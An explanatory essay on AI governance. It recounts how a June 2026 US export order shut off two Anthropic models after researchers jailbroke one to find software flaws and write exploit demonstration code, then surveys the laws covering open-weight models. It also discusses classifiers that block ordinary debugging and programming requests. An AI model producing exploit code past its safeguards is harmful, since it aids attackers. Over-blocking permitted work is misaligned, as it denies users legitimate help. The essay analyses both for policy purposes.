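Anthropic itself decided who should have access to Mythos Preview. In June 2026, the US government briefly took over that decision for two newer models, which showed both the reach and the dangers of governed deployment.

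On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department issued the licence order that led Anthropic to switch both models off. The order covered foreign people inside the United States as well as abroad. The department didn't publish the order at the time, but the main facts are well established. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order, and Anthropic later gave a detailed account.

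The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight older and weaker models on the same tasks. Several found the same flaws, and all eight could write the same demonstration code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defence, but if it is right, the order denied everyone a model over something that a freely available one could already do.

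On 26 June, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, writing in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the change to two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

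Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It also began working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools. If such a scale had existed on 12 June, the government might have seen that the added risk was small.

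The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely wasn't an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that nobody outside the government could tell why it had singled out Anthropic, a company it was already in dispute with.

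For people worried about concentrated power, this is a bad precedent, because an unpublished letter from one department cut off customers worldwide within a day and they had no say. The speed is encouraging to people worried about misuse, because the same power could stop a model that really was helping terrorists. But it couldn't stop GLM-5.2, whose weights became public while both Anthropic models were switched off. CAISI (2026) finished assessing that model on 8 July, about three weeks after its release.

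### Which laws reach open-weight models

The US federal framework for new models is mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to work with the government before releasing their most capable models, and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Developers can still face pressure to cooperate. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would start its next release with a small group of partners.

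Some US states have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and adds independent audits from 2028.

California's law applies to developers that publish weights as well as to those that sell access, but it doesn't let the state block a release. The heaviest duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up can publish a very capable model without meeting them. A foreign developer with no assets in the United States may also ignore a fine.

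The European Union's AI Act excuses developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, unless a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test for serious risks, protect the weights against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the weights were already published, such an order would affect the official download page and perhaps European hosting companies, but not private copies.

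China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public inside the country, so they have little effect on model weights that people download abroad. But the Chinese government could tell Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, which would slow the spread of open-weight models more than any American or European law, since most of the best ones are Chinese.

An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most of the leading developers of open and closed models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither step limits what a developer may publish.

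None of these rules requires developers to get a general licence before publishing dangerous weights. They mostly require developers to test, explain and report. That may discourage a careful company from a reckless release, but the duty to report an incident arises after the weights have been released.

### What governing costs

Governed deployment also blocks people it should help. The investigators at Hugging Face couldn't use leading closed models on their attack logs, and Fable 5's classifiers block some ordinary debugging. A mistaken block helps attackers if it delays a repair. Project Glasswing sensibly chose defenders whose software affects many other people, but most small security teams had to wait for access.

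Filters can keep blocking legitimate requests after they have become less useful against attackers. Suppose a company's filters stop 95% of malicious hacking requests and 5% of legitimate ones. When an equally capable open-weight model appears, many attackers can switch to it, so the filters prevent much less harm, but the legitimate customers who stay still lose 5% of their requests. The company should then consider relaxing its filters for that ability and moving its strictest controls to newer abilities. It should not do this automatically, because the least careful publisher would then set the rules for everyone, and an unskilled criminal may still find a hosted model easier to use.

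Support for rules also weakens when developers fear being the only one to comply. Anthropic objected to the June order, warning that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. But the order applied only to Anthropic, whose customers could switch to a competitor or download a Chinese model. A rule that drives users from a monitored service to an unmonitored one can leave the public less safe.

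The table compares unregulated proliferation with how governed deployment could work if the rules covered every developer of a dangerous model. The systems in place in 2026 fall short of the right-hand column, mainly because they don't cover everyone.

| | Unregulated proliferation | Governed deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone with the hardware, or a host that asks no questions | Most people get most abilities, and vetted users get the dangerous ones |
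| Detection | Investigators usually start with the victim | The provider's logs can reveal an attack in progress, though stolen accounts confuse the picture |
| Recall | Impossible for private copies | Possible within a day, including by mistake |
| Preparation time | None if the first capable model is open-weight | Months or longer, depending on how soon others can build the same thing |
| Accountability | Users are hard to trace | Developers and customers are identifiable, but officials may act in secret |
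| Innovation | Anyone can adapt a model without permission | Some useful work is slower, and some needs approval |
| Concentration of power | More people can use AI independently, though chips stay in few hands | A few companies and officials decide who gets the strongest abilities |
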